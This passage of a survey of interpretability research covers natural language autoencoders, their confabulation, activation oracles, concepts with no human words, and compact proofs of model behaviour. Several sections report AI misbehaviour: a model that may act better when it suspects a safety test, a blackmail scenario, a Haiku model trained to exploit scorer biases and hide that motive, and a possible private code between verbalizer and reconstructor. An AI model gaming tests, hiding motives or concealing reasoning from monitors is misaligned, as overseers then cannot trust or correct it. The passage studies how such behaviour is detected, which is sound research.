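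Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were more often true, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat repetition as a sign of reliability. This is a reasonable rough guide, but the repeated claims aren't independent evidence. Nearby tokens share much of their context, and the same verbalizer describes them all, so it may repeat a mistake.

False claims did not become less common during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had some reason to expect that they would, because deleting a true claim from a description usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim did more harm if the claim was related to the text than if it was unrelated. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* takes this as evidence that the loss rewards closeness instead of truth. For example, a description that names the wrong king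 of the right dynasty still helps the reconstructor find roughly the right activation.

Training makes some NLAs confabulate more. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) repeated the training on three open models and found that as reconstruction improved, the text contradicted or failed to support a larger share of the claims. That share was between 76% and 93% in four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models.

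In one case, the source text gave Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave three different invented names. Yet a language model given only the released NLAs' descriptions could pick the true continuation of a text from ten options at least 96% of the time. The descriptions therefore contain a lot of information about the text, even though most of their claims fail the check. Some unsupported claims might be true of the activation, since a model can predict something the text hasn't mentioned, but this doesn't easily explain three different names for one man.

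### Starting from false descriptions

Zhang and Turner tested how much an NLA depends on Claude's summaries. In one experiment, every summary ended with a statement that Carthage must be destroyed. Fewer than 100 steps of reinforcement learning removed the statement completely, presumably because it took up space without helping the reconstructor. Summaries that expressed a love of Carthage throughout also had almost no lasting effect.

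In the main experiment, they told Claude to make every statement in its summaries false. They trained one NLA on these summaries and another on ordinary ones, both for the small model Qwen2.5-7B. They then had Claude judge which claims were plausible given the text.

| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
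| Plausible claims after training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs rebuilt activations almost equally well, although one produced about ten times as many plausible claims. This is the same problem as the swapped labels in the toy example, but in a real model. It may arise partly because even the false summaries usually quoted the last token correctly. Zhang and Turner trained another NLA using only the final paragraph of the ordinary summaries, which describes the last token, and it scored 0.67. Most of the score may therefore come from a small part of the description, so errors in the rest barely lower it.

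They tested a single small model with less training data than Anthropic used, and even their ordinary NLA was much less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.6 NLA had an FVE of only 0.61, so a better reconstruction score doesn't mean more accurate text across models, either.

### Changing the reward

Lek and colleagues argue that the usual loss also ignores some useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The description "east or west" rules out half the possibilities, but east and west average to zero, so a reconstructor that must give a single answer can't use it to improve its expected score.

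Flow-NLA instead gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and rewards the verbalizer when the description helps remove the noise. If the noisy copy could be either east or north, the description "east or west" is enough to show that the activation is east. The table shows the share of claims that the text contradicted or did not support.

| Model | Anthropic's released NLA | Standard training, repeated | Flow-NLA |
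|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93% | 84% | 72% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83% | 78% | 61% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | none released | 81% | 73% |

The descriptions stayed about as useful for predicting properties of the text and what came next. This is an improvement, but most claims still failed the check, and the new reward, like the old one, doesn't require claims to be true.

A more direct approach, used in *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, is to add a reward for facts that match the source text. This reduced false names in an NLA for one model, Qwen 3.6-27B, but the check recognises only exact matches. Lek and colleagues also warn that supervision from the source text could steer descriptions away from information that is present only in the activation. That would undermine the main reason to use an NLA, which is to learn things that can't be learned by reading the text.

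### Looking for a hidden code

A verbalizer and reconstructor that train together could develop a private code, such as conveying information through paragraph order. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the paragraphs, paraphrasing them and translating them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. FVE fell only slightly, and this drop didn't grow during training. FVE fell much further when they cut the text to two or three sentences or removed contradictory statements, but these changes also remove ordinary information.

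The test is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording, but it can't rule out a code made of false claims, because a faithful translation keeps those claims. In the toy example, calling a car "bateau" would work as well as calling it "boat" if the reconstructor can read French.

Another approach is to compare the original reconstructor with one that wasn't trained with the verbalizer, as *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also does. Denamganaï used such an outside reconstructor to pick which of several accounts of a conversation best fitted a description. For Qwen2.5-7B, it did no worse than the original. For Gemma-3-12B, the original did better when the accounts kept their exact wording, which suggests that the verbalizer and its original reconstructor had developed some private conventions.

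### Whether a model suspects a test

Anthropic uses NLAs to look for signs that a model thinks it is being tested, because a model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. In the blackmail test from the previous section, Opus 4.6 sometimes refused to blackmail anyone and did not write that it suspected a test, but the NLA's descriptions included phrases such as "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

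Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted a response as "aware" if the description of at least one of 50 randomly chosen tokens referred to being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that 16% of responses met this criterion in a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% on a popular coding benchmark, and under 1% in ordinary conversations with Claude.

Nobody can check these rates against what the model believes, so the researchers changed conditions that ought to affect its suspicion. They steered the model with the difference between its activations on a prompt that told it about testing and on a matched control prompt. On all six tests they tried, steering towards testing increased the NLA's measure of awareness and steering away reduced it. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven tests to be more realistic, and the measure fell or stayed the same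 on each, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

These results show that the measure tracks something connected with tests. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that it could be tracking the prompt's artificial style or the benchmark's format, since the same changes would affect those too. In the original study, the NLA flagged two of 50 real coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing tests. This supports the concern, since a description can evidently mention testing because that is the topic, even when the model has no reason to suspect that it is being tested.

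Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare conditions, not to estimate how confident a model is that it is in a test. The exact percentages depend on an arbitrary choice of 50 tokens, and in the blackmail test the model wrote that it suspected a test in more responses than the NLA flagged.

Researchers can check an NLA against a known answer if they plant the answer themselves. In one experiment, they trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed biases in the system that scores its responses, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and to hide this. Without access to the model's training data, an AI auditor identified the hidden motive in 12–15% of attempts with an NLA, compared with less than 3% with other tools. However, the researchers built the NLA from the altered model, so the verbalizer could have inherited information about the biases.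 It may have detected something related to chocolate in an activation and filled in the rest from that information. The description would still help an auditor, but it would be poor evidence of what that activation contains.

### Asking an activation a question

Other methods train a language model to answer questions about activations. LatentQA uses conversations in which a hidden instruction determines some property, so researchers know the right answer. Activation oracles add other training tasks, such as answering yes-or-no questions and predicting the text before or after the activation. A user can ask these models something specific, such as which language the text is in. NLAs don't need known answers for their main training, and their output may include something the user hadn't thought to ask about.

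A question can also suggest its own answer. Someone who asks an oracle whether the model thinks the user is Russian may get a plausible "yes" that has little to do with the activation. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple changes in wording changed the scores by up to ten percentage points. When they asked one oracle about a request to bypass electronic locks, it invented an explanation about memorable brand names.

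*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) raises a more basic problem. On some tasks, a language model can answer the question equally well from the original text, so high accuracy doesn't show that a method has read anything from the activation. The same applies to many tests of NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all of their quantitative tests.

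### Choosing between two believable accounts

Denamganaï tested whether descriptions help distinguish true accounts from false ones. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account, then made believable false versions by changing one or two claims. Another language model had to pick out the true account using only one source of evidence. The score is how much better it did than with mismatched evidence, on a scale where 100% is perfect.

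| Evidence | Gain |
|---|---|
| The conversation itself | 92–100% |
| NLA description | 12% for Qwen, about 25% for Gemma |
| Activation oracle's answer | 19% |
| Logit lens | at most 7% |

The NLA descriptions were much better for identifying which conversation an activation came from. This fits the earlier finding that NLAs capture themes better than details. Different conversations usually have different themes, while the false accounts kept the theme and changed the details.

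A single activation might lack the details needed for this task. In another experiment, Denamganaï could rule out that explanation. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt. A linear probe could detect from the activations whether the hint had caused the answer, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint, so the verbalizer left out information that was present in the activations.

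Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether NLAs help to predict a model's behaviour. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30. Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict whether changes like this would affect a behaviour, and it did no better with an NLA, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder than with the conversation alone. Two other companies' models gave similar results.

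The NLA's output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but it explicitly linked them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted motives are easier to find because they involve ideas that don't belong in the conversation, such as biased scoring during a request for a recipe. The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually already in the prompt, so a description that repeats it adds little.

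### Fluent sentences and trust

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* gives an example of a description that says both that the activation appears with apologetic words such as "unfortunately" and that the model has chosen to break bad news gently. The first claim may be enough to rebuild the activation. Readers care about the second, but the reconstruction score could be just as high if it were missing or false. A reader who sees both claims in one sentence can't tell that the score supports only the first.

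Anthropic subtitled its announcement "Turning Claude's thoughts into text" and described NLAs as a method that "does speak for itself". Some journalists went further and wrote that NLAs reveal a model's actual thoughts. In the announcement, Anthropic also warned that descriptions can be wrong and advised people to read them for themes. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026), who released a public demonstration on Neuronpedia, likewise call confabulation a significant shortcoming and ask for tests that are hard to game.

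None of these studies measured how much people trust the descriptions, and the judges in Denamganaï's experiments were language models. But there are reasons to expect people to trust the descriptions too much. People shown heat maps believed many wrong predictions, and people's confidence in their descriptions of visual features was a poor guide to their understanding. Prose may make this worse because its errors are harder to notice. When the logit lens fails, it often produces fragments such as "vah", which are easy to recognize as failures, whereas an NLA's false sentences can be as fluent as its true ones.

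The advice to read for themes reduces the risk, but a reader can often get the theme from the conversation itself. Claims about the model's reasoning would be more valuable, but the confabulation studies check claims against the text, so they can't estimate how often claims about reasoning are wrong. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* therefore recommends printing claims about what an activation does separately from claims that only identify it. To test a claim about what an activation does, researchers could edit the claim, as they did with the rabbit, and steer the model with the resulting change in the reconstruction. If the edit doesn't change the reconstruction, they would mark the claim as unverified.

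## Concepts for which people have no word

A natural language autoencoder can describe an activation only in words that people already use. If a network has learned something that no language has a word for, the description will leave it out or substitute the nearest familiar idea. Chess is a good place to look for such concepts because programs have long played better than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess only by playing against itself. They searched its network for ideas that people lack and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

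### Extracting an idea from AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and proposes moves, with a search through possible continuations. For any position, the search produces one line of play that AlphaZero prefers and others that it rates lower. Schut and colleagues assumed that some idea explains the preference, and that a direction *v* in the network's activations represents this idea. They looked for the simplest direction that separates the two lines:

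minimise Σ |*v*ᵢ| such that *v* · *z*⁺(*t*) ≥ *v* · *z*⁻(*t*) at every move *t*

Here *z*⁺(*t*) is the activation after *t* moves of the preferred line, and *z*⁻(*t*) is the activation after *t* moves of a worse one. If the plan is to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. A vector of zeros would satisfy the formula as written, so in practice the inequality has to hold by some margin.

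Suppose each activation has two numbers and the margin is 1. The preferred line gives (3, 1) and then (4, 2), and the worse line gives (1, 1) and then (2, 3). The simplest solution is *v* = (0.5, 0), which puts the preferred line ahead by exactly 1 after each move and ignores the second number. Other positions where *v* also separates the preferred line from a worse one serve as further examples of the idea.

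To find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late, the researchers used positions where two strong versions of the program chose different moves. The first of two filters kept only ideas that another network could learn. The researchers took an earlier copy of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in the example positions, trained it to imitate the final version on some of the examples, and tested it on the rest. It improved much more than a copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

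The second filter was for novelty. The researchers ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network and found the main directions in each set of activations. They then compared how well the two sets of directions could rebuild *v*:

novelty = (error using *k* directions from human games) − (error using *k* directions from AlphaZero's games)

An idea passed if its score was positive for every *k* tested, which removed 27.1% of the remaining ideas. But the score measures what appears in human games, not what people know. A player may understand an idea and still rarely use it, because working out whether it works in a given position takes more calculation than a person can do.

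In one example from Schut and colleagues, a grandmaster makes the natural move of developing a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, which draws a pawn forward to attack it, and then retreats to e3 anyway. The pawn's advance weakens the black king, so White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. Strong players know how to provoke a weakness and how to sacrifice a queen, and Schut and colleagues say the novelty lies in combining the two. They describe the idea as using the opponent's tactical weaknesses for strategic and preventive ends, often while improving one's own pieces. That description would fit many chess plans, and they acknowledge that it may not capture the idea.

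### Teaching four grandmasters

The grandmasters therefore learned from puzzles instead of descriptions. Each worked on three or four ideas, and no two players had the same ones. They first tried four puzzles for each idea without help. Next they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, but without labels showing which puzzles shared an idea. Finally they tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's.

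| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(The published table gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would fit 7 of 16 better than 7 of 15.)

Scores rose for eight of the 13 ideas, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per idea, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. If each idea counts as one observation, eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles can't produce a standard error below about 0.32. The average gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still unlikely to be luck but is much weaker evidence than the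 published figures imply.

A bigger problem is that the players had no comparison group. The researchers compared the student network with a copy trained on random positions, which is how they knew it had learned something specific to each idea. The grandmasters may simply have learned to look for odd, un-human moves, which would help with any AlphaZero puzzle. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that players at this level already search for non-obvious moves. They call the study a proof of concept. A larger study could show some players AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles and see whether they improve as much.

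### What a learner can reach

Been Kim, who worked on the study and had earlier developed TCAV, borrows the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of a "zone of proximal development", the gap between what a learner can do alone and what they can do with help from someone more capable. World champions were the obvious students for AlphaZero because its ideas were more likely to fall within their zone than anyone else's. On this view, whether someone can understand a concept depends on their current ability, which can change. A club player may need some years of training before they can learn a concept that a champion can learn now.

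Someone can acquire a concept without having a word for it. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes testing this by having the person predict whether the concept applies to new examples and comparing their answers with the machine's. This is a version of Doshi-Velez and Kim's forward simulation, applied to a single concept.

Teaching by example may not work as well outside chess. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises an excerpt from a book by the reporter Grace Huckins, who points out that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles. A grandmaster can win games with an idea they can't explain, but scientists would probably be dissatisfied with methods they couldn't fully explain to their colleagues. The physicist Mario Krenn expects computers to produce physics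 solutions that physicists can't understand, and hopes that other tools, possibly also based on AI, will break them into manageable pieces.

### Coining words for a model's concepts

To discuss a model's concepts, scientists will need names for them. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose new words, or neologisms. One of their arguments is that existing words can bias how people understand a model's concepts. For example, researchers gave the name "sentiment neuron" to a neuron whose activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Calling its concept "sentiment-M", with M for machine, would remind people that the machine's category probably differs from theirs in ways nobody has yet worked out. New words can also combine with old ones, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

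Hewitt and colleagues concede that existing words may be enough to describe any concept, but they think the description would often be too long to be useful. Their argument is therefore weaker than their title. It shows that people would find new words convenient, but not that a model's concepts are impossible to describe with existing ones.

One method adds a token to a language model's vocabulary and trains only that token's embedding, the list of numbers the model starts from when it processes the token. Training continues until a prompt such as "Give me a ~ answer", with the new token in place of "~", produces the kind of answer the researchers want.

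Most of their first experiments taught the model human concepts, such as answers of a given length, but one tried to learn a concept from the model. Gemma, a small language model from Google, rated several of its own answers to each question, and the researchers trained the new word to capture the difference between the highest-rated and lowest-rated ones. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive recipe. When asked for one that was "extremely not" good, it refused on safety grounds. On average, Gemma rated its answers 3.8 out of 5 for the first kind of request and 3.2 for the second. The new word seems to refer to Gemma's own standard, but the researchers learned what that standard was by reading the answers, and they could describe it in plain English.

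### Asking the model what the new word means

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple properties and then asked Gemma what each word meant. They checked each definition by putting it into the prompt in place of the new word and measuring whether the answers changed in the same way. In the table, 0% is Gemma's normal behaviour and 100% is the behaviour in the training examples.

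| Property | New word | Long definition | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model, wrote the long definitions by summarising Gemma's answers to a questionnaire. They work surprisingly well, considering that training never included a description of any of the words. But a definition can produce the right behaviour without conveying what the word means. The definition for "wrong answers" includes instructions to reply with a random word or a string of characters. Such replies count as wrong answers, so the definition scores above 100%, although a reader would not learn from it that the word stood for incorrect answers in general.

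In an informal experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the new word trained to produce one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's replies fell from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median reply from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never been trained on the new word, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that has a similar effect on models to the original word, though people see no apparent relation between the two.

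Some of the other synonyms seem to reflect where training began more than what the new word came to mean. The embedding for frequent use of "like" started as a copy of the embedding for "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". The embedding for short answers started as a copy of the one for "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". It would also help to know how often words that Gemma had not suggested shorten the answers. Not every word does, since "record", another suggested synonym for one-sentence answers, had no effect.

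People had chosen all seven properties and could already name them. The closest to a machine's own concept was "likely", which describes an answer that Gemini considers more probable than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 28% of the time after seeing five examples in the prompt, and 67% of the time with a new word. So one model can pass a hard-to-describe concept to another through a single token. The experiment did not test whether a person could learn to recognise a "likely" answer.

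### Locating a representation and saying what it means

Pierucci and colleagues are interested in something stronger than ideas that people haven't had yet. They write *M* for all the distinctions that a model represents and uses, and *H* for those that people can adequately relate to their own concepts. The remainder is

*X* = *M* \ *H*

and they call its members xeno-representations. An idea that a grandmaster can learn from AlphaZero belongs in *H*, however surprising it was at first. A xeno-representation would stay unexplained even if researchers had complete access to the network and the model tried to report everything it could.

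Researchers could still study a xeno-representation, because they can locate a representation without knowing what it means. Someone who knew nothing about the toy review model's vocabulary could locate one by finding neuron 4, recording which inputs activate it, and showing that setting it to zero changes the verdict on "not bad". Saying that neuron 4 stands for denied criticism is a further step, which nobody could take with a xeno-representation.

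Pierucci and colleagues describe a hypothetical feature that is active for a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late branch that changes a program's result. "Violated expectation" roughly fits all four, but the model might be using a more precise distinction that people don't make. To be a candidate for a concept without a word, a structure would have to recur reliably and have specific effects when researchers change it, and every attempt to give it a stable label would have to fail.

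The last criterion is the hardest to apply, because failing to find a label doesn't show that none exists. One of Bricken and colleagues' base64 features seemed to follow no rule until they worked out what it responded to. A dictionary can also merge several ordinary concepts into one entry, which would be hard to label even though people have words for each concept.

A representation's distance from known words is also an unreliable sign that people have no word for its concept. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) trained tokens for instructions such as answering in French, along with an "and" token for combining them. The French token ended up closest to the word "French", but the "and" token was not near any interpretable part of the vocabulary, even though the researchers knew what it did because they had trained it to combine instructions.

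### Whether the methods find what they look for

Interpretability researchers keep finding familiar concepts, such as sentiment, refusal and the Golden Gate Bridge. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why a vast universe shows no sign of other civilisations. They answer that researchers have mostly searched where they expected to find something. Probes, TCAV and Network Dissection all start from human labels. Sparse autoencoders don't, but people usually judge the resulting features by whether they can label them.

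The charge is fair, since researchers tuned even their sparse autoencoders partly to get features that made sense to them. A method chosen this way will underrepresent features that people can't interpret. This bias explains why researchers might have missed xeno-representations, but it isn't evidence that any exist.

Some concepts are ordinary even though they have no short name. For example, many of the autoencoder features that match no word in the J-space concern things like the first digit of a page range.

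Smell is a more promising example. Neural networks have learned maps of odours from the structure of molecules, and Pierucci and colleagues report that one such map also predicts receptor, brain and behavioural responses in distantly related animals. People can smell many differences between odours but have few words for them, and an electronic nose can register differences that people cannot smell. A network trained on its signals could easily learn useful distinctions that have no everyday name. But chemists might still be able to describe these distinctions in terms of molecules, and then they would not be xeno-representations.

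### More properties than descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that some properties of a network's activations cannot be described. Let *Z* be the set of all possible activations at some point in a network. Any property of activations, such as "the refusal direction is above 2", picks out a subset of *Z*, so the set of all properties is the set of all subsets of *Z*. If *Z* is infinite, this set is uncountable, meaning that no endless list could include every member. Descriptions are finite strings of symbols, and an endless list can include all of those, so there are too few descriptions to cover every property.

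Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so *Z* is finite and one can describe any property by listing the activations that have it, but the list can be very long. Ten neurons that are each either on or off have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states and 2¹⁰²⁴ possible properties, a number with 309 digits. Almost all of these properties have no description much shorter than a full list of which states have the property and which don't.

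But a panel of ten light bulbs has just as many properties, and nobody thinks it uses the ones people can't describe. Pierucci and colleagues grant this. Most of these subsets are arbitrary, and experiments are needed to find out whether a trained model uses any that people can't describe.

Another weakness of the infinite version of the argument is that the properties it proves indescribable can't be the ones researchers are looking for. Pierucci and colleagues allow descriptions in mathematics and computer code as well as in ordinary language. A network's weights are finite, and together with a rule such as "neuron 5 is above 2" they describe exactly which inputs have that property. Any distinction that researchers can locate in a network therefore already has a finite description. Researchers need a description short enough for a person to use, and counting subsets doesn't show whether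 one exists for any particular model.

### Reasons to expect overlap

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, and developers then train them further on human instructions and preferences. Human categories are among the strongest regularities in this material, so a model that predicts it well will probably represent many of them. Pierucci and colleagues agree, but they deny that everything useful for prediction must also be a human category.

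AlphaZero provides better evidence that people and networks share concepts because it had no human games to imitate. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could still read many human chess concepts from its activations. People and AlphaZero apparently arrived at some of the same ideas because the ideas are useful in chess.

The overlap may be smaller in the later stages of a network. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could read concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones. They describe this as a drift toward "alien representations". The drop shows that the human concepts became harder to read, but it doesn't show that alien ones replaced them. The deeper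 layers may instead be choosing a move, much as the last layers of a language model focus on predicting the next token.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect the gap to widen as machines surpass people, since by definition people don't yet know how to do what only machines can do. This doesn't quite follow, because a machine could outperform people by applying familiar concepts faster and more consistently, as early chess engines did.

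### Plato, Aristotle and the distance between examples

Comparing networks with one another gives a broader argument for overlap. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reports that as vision models and language models grow, they become more similar in which examples they represent as close together and which as far apart. A vision model given only pictures and a language model given only captions might both place a beagle near a poodle and far from a bus. The paper proposes that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which it likens to Plato's ideal reality. If people's concepts also reflect that reality, networks should come to share them.

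Two networks can give things the same nearest neighbours but arrange the more distant things differently. Suppose one network places six things along a line, with cat and dog at 0 and 1, car and bus at 10 and 11, and apple and pear at 30 and 31. A second network swaps the positions of the vehicles and the fruit. Each thing has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, but animals are closer to vehicles in the first and closer to fruit in the second.

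*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that only the agreement about neighbours is well supported. Similarity scores tend to rise with the number of neurons in a layer, even for unrelated networks. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs, so their best score tends to be higher by chance. After correcting for both effects, the study found little evidence of global convergence, but the agreement about neighbours remained. It calls this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and presents it as a refinement of the Platonic one.

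Two replies dispute how much the correction shows. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the local measure depended on which examples are related, while the global measures also depended on exact distances. When the study compared relations, agreement generally grew with model size at both local and global scales, but convergence weakened at both as the comparison required more exact distances. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the correction for picking the best pair of layers can itself remove the growth in global similarity, so they consider global convergence an open question.

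*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic objection that none of these scores establishes what a representation is about. Philosophers call a related puzzle the disjunction problem. If a state responds to both cats and cars, it might stand for cats, for cars, or for "cat or car", and finding a similar state in another network doesn't settle which.

Even complete convergence would leave open whether *X* is empty, because two networks could share a distinction that people don't make. The argument for overlap also needs a premise that connects networks to people. Pierucci and colleagues mention one, the Universal Representation Hypothesis, according to which features that separately trained networks share are especially likely to match responses in the human brain. If this is true, the best place to look for xeno-representations would be among features that only one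 network has. Paulo and Belrose found that recurring dictionary features had better labels, but this is at most very weak evidence for this idea, because the dictionaries they compared described the same model.

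## Using internals without an account people can read

People can use a direction in a network without being able to say what it means. A program can raise an alarm when an activation points far enough along that direction, or use the direction to steer the model. If that is enough to keep a model safe, people don't need a readable account of its internals. Some critics think such an account is impossible for a large model.

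### Terabytes and a paragraph

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue both points in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an AI Frontiers essay. They criticise mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour by finding the neurons and connections responsible for it. They think this is the wrong level at which to study a complex system, in which a huge number of weakly connected parts together behave in ways that no part does alone. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracing every molecule, and drivers often can't say why they chose one parking space over another.

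They also argue that an explanation people can use would have to be more than a billion times smaller than the model. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte. If such a short explanation existed, they reason, engineers could probably build a far smaller model that did the same job. The cases left out of such a short summary would also be mostly unusual ones, which are often the dangerous ones.

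The essay supports this with the field's track record, including the visualizations, heat maps and BERT neurons described in earlier sections. It also cites a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Researchers spent months finding a group of components involved in one task, but those components did worse at the task when its format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns from all this research "roughly nonexistent".

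That verdict is too harsh. Some heat maps failed the test with random weights, for example, but the plain gradient and GradCAM passed it. The argument from size is also weaker than it seems. One sentence explaining that an encyclopedia is in alphabetical order is enough to help a reader find any article, but not to rebuild the articles. Similarly, if much of a language model's size comes from stored facts, a short account of how the model works needn't make a smaller model possible. People also seldom need to explain a whole model, and the reason for a single refusal might fit in a paragraph.

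These replies don't answer their point about unusual cases, since knowing that an encyclopedia is alphabetical doesn't help anyone find its mistakes.

Cammarata is far more hopeful and thinks people can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. But the labels for a single token still wouldn't fit in a paragraph.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, accept that complexity is the main obstacle but still expect a theory that people can read. It would describe averages and totals, such as how a model's error falls as the model grows, just as physicists describe a gas without following each particle. They note that a map showing every detail of the world would be as big as the world and of little use. Such a theory would explain how networks learn in general, but probably not why a particular model gave a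 particular answer.

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, in which researchers find a direction across many neurons that corresponds to a property such as honesty, then use it to detect or change that property. They argue that researchers don't have to explain the direction in terms of smaller parts.

### Proving that a model finds the largest number

One way to find out how much an explanation leaves out is to turn it into a proof. Jason Gross and colleagues did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained small transformers with one attention layer and no neurons to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest.

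There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible lists of four numbers, so a computer can run the model on every one and count the right answers. This proves the model's exact accuracy without anyone having to understand how the model works. But with lists of 20 numbers there would be about 10³⁶ cases, too many for any computer. A shorter proof has to use some knowledge of how the model works.

These models give more attention to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. In a simplified version, each number in the list receives some attention, and the model outputs the number whose copies receive the most in total. Suppose every number gets more than three times as much attention as the next smaller number. Then the model always outputs the largest number in the list, because even three copies of the next smaller one receive less attention in total. A computer can prove this by checking 63 ratios,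 one for each pair of consecutive numbers.

Now suppose that 62 of the ratios are above 3, but 41 gets only 2.5 times as much attention as 40.

| Proof | What the computer checks | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on everything | 16,777,216 lists | all but 4 lists |
| Count every list whose largest number is 41 as a possible error | 63 ratios | 98.3% |
| Work out which of those lists can fail | 63 ratios and a few sums | all but 4 lists |

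The four failures are the lists with one 41 and three 40s, in any order. Hendrycks and Hiscott worry about this sort of exception, which a summary such as "larger numbers get much more attention" would hide. The proof in the second row doesn't identify the four lists either, but it shows that the summary is wrong about at most 1.7% of lists.

Real models copy imperfectly, and the attention they give a number depends partly on the last number in the list. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and tried them on 151 models. The table gives approximate results for four of the strategies.

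| Proof | Main factor in its length | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 64⁴, or 16.8 million | 99.9% |
| Find the worst case for each set of three numbers | 64³, or 262,144 | over 95% |
| Assume the worst about attention and copying separately | 64², or 4,096 | just over 80% |
| Also replace the model's weights with simple approximations | 64², with less arithmetic | about 30% |

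The second proof uses the fact that once the largest number and the last number are fixed, the hardest lists for the model are those in which all the remaining numbers are the same. So it only has to cover three different numbers at a time. The models are right about 99.9% of the time. All four proofs are correct, but the shorter ones guarantee a lower accuracy.

Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs required more understanding of the model, and that explanations closer to what the model does gave tighter guarantees. This makes a proof a good test of an explanation's faithfulness, because a plausible but false explanation won't yield a strong guarantee.

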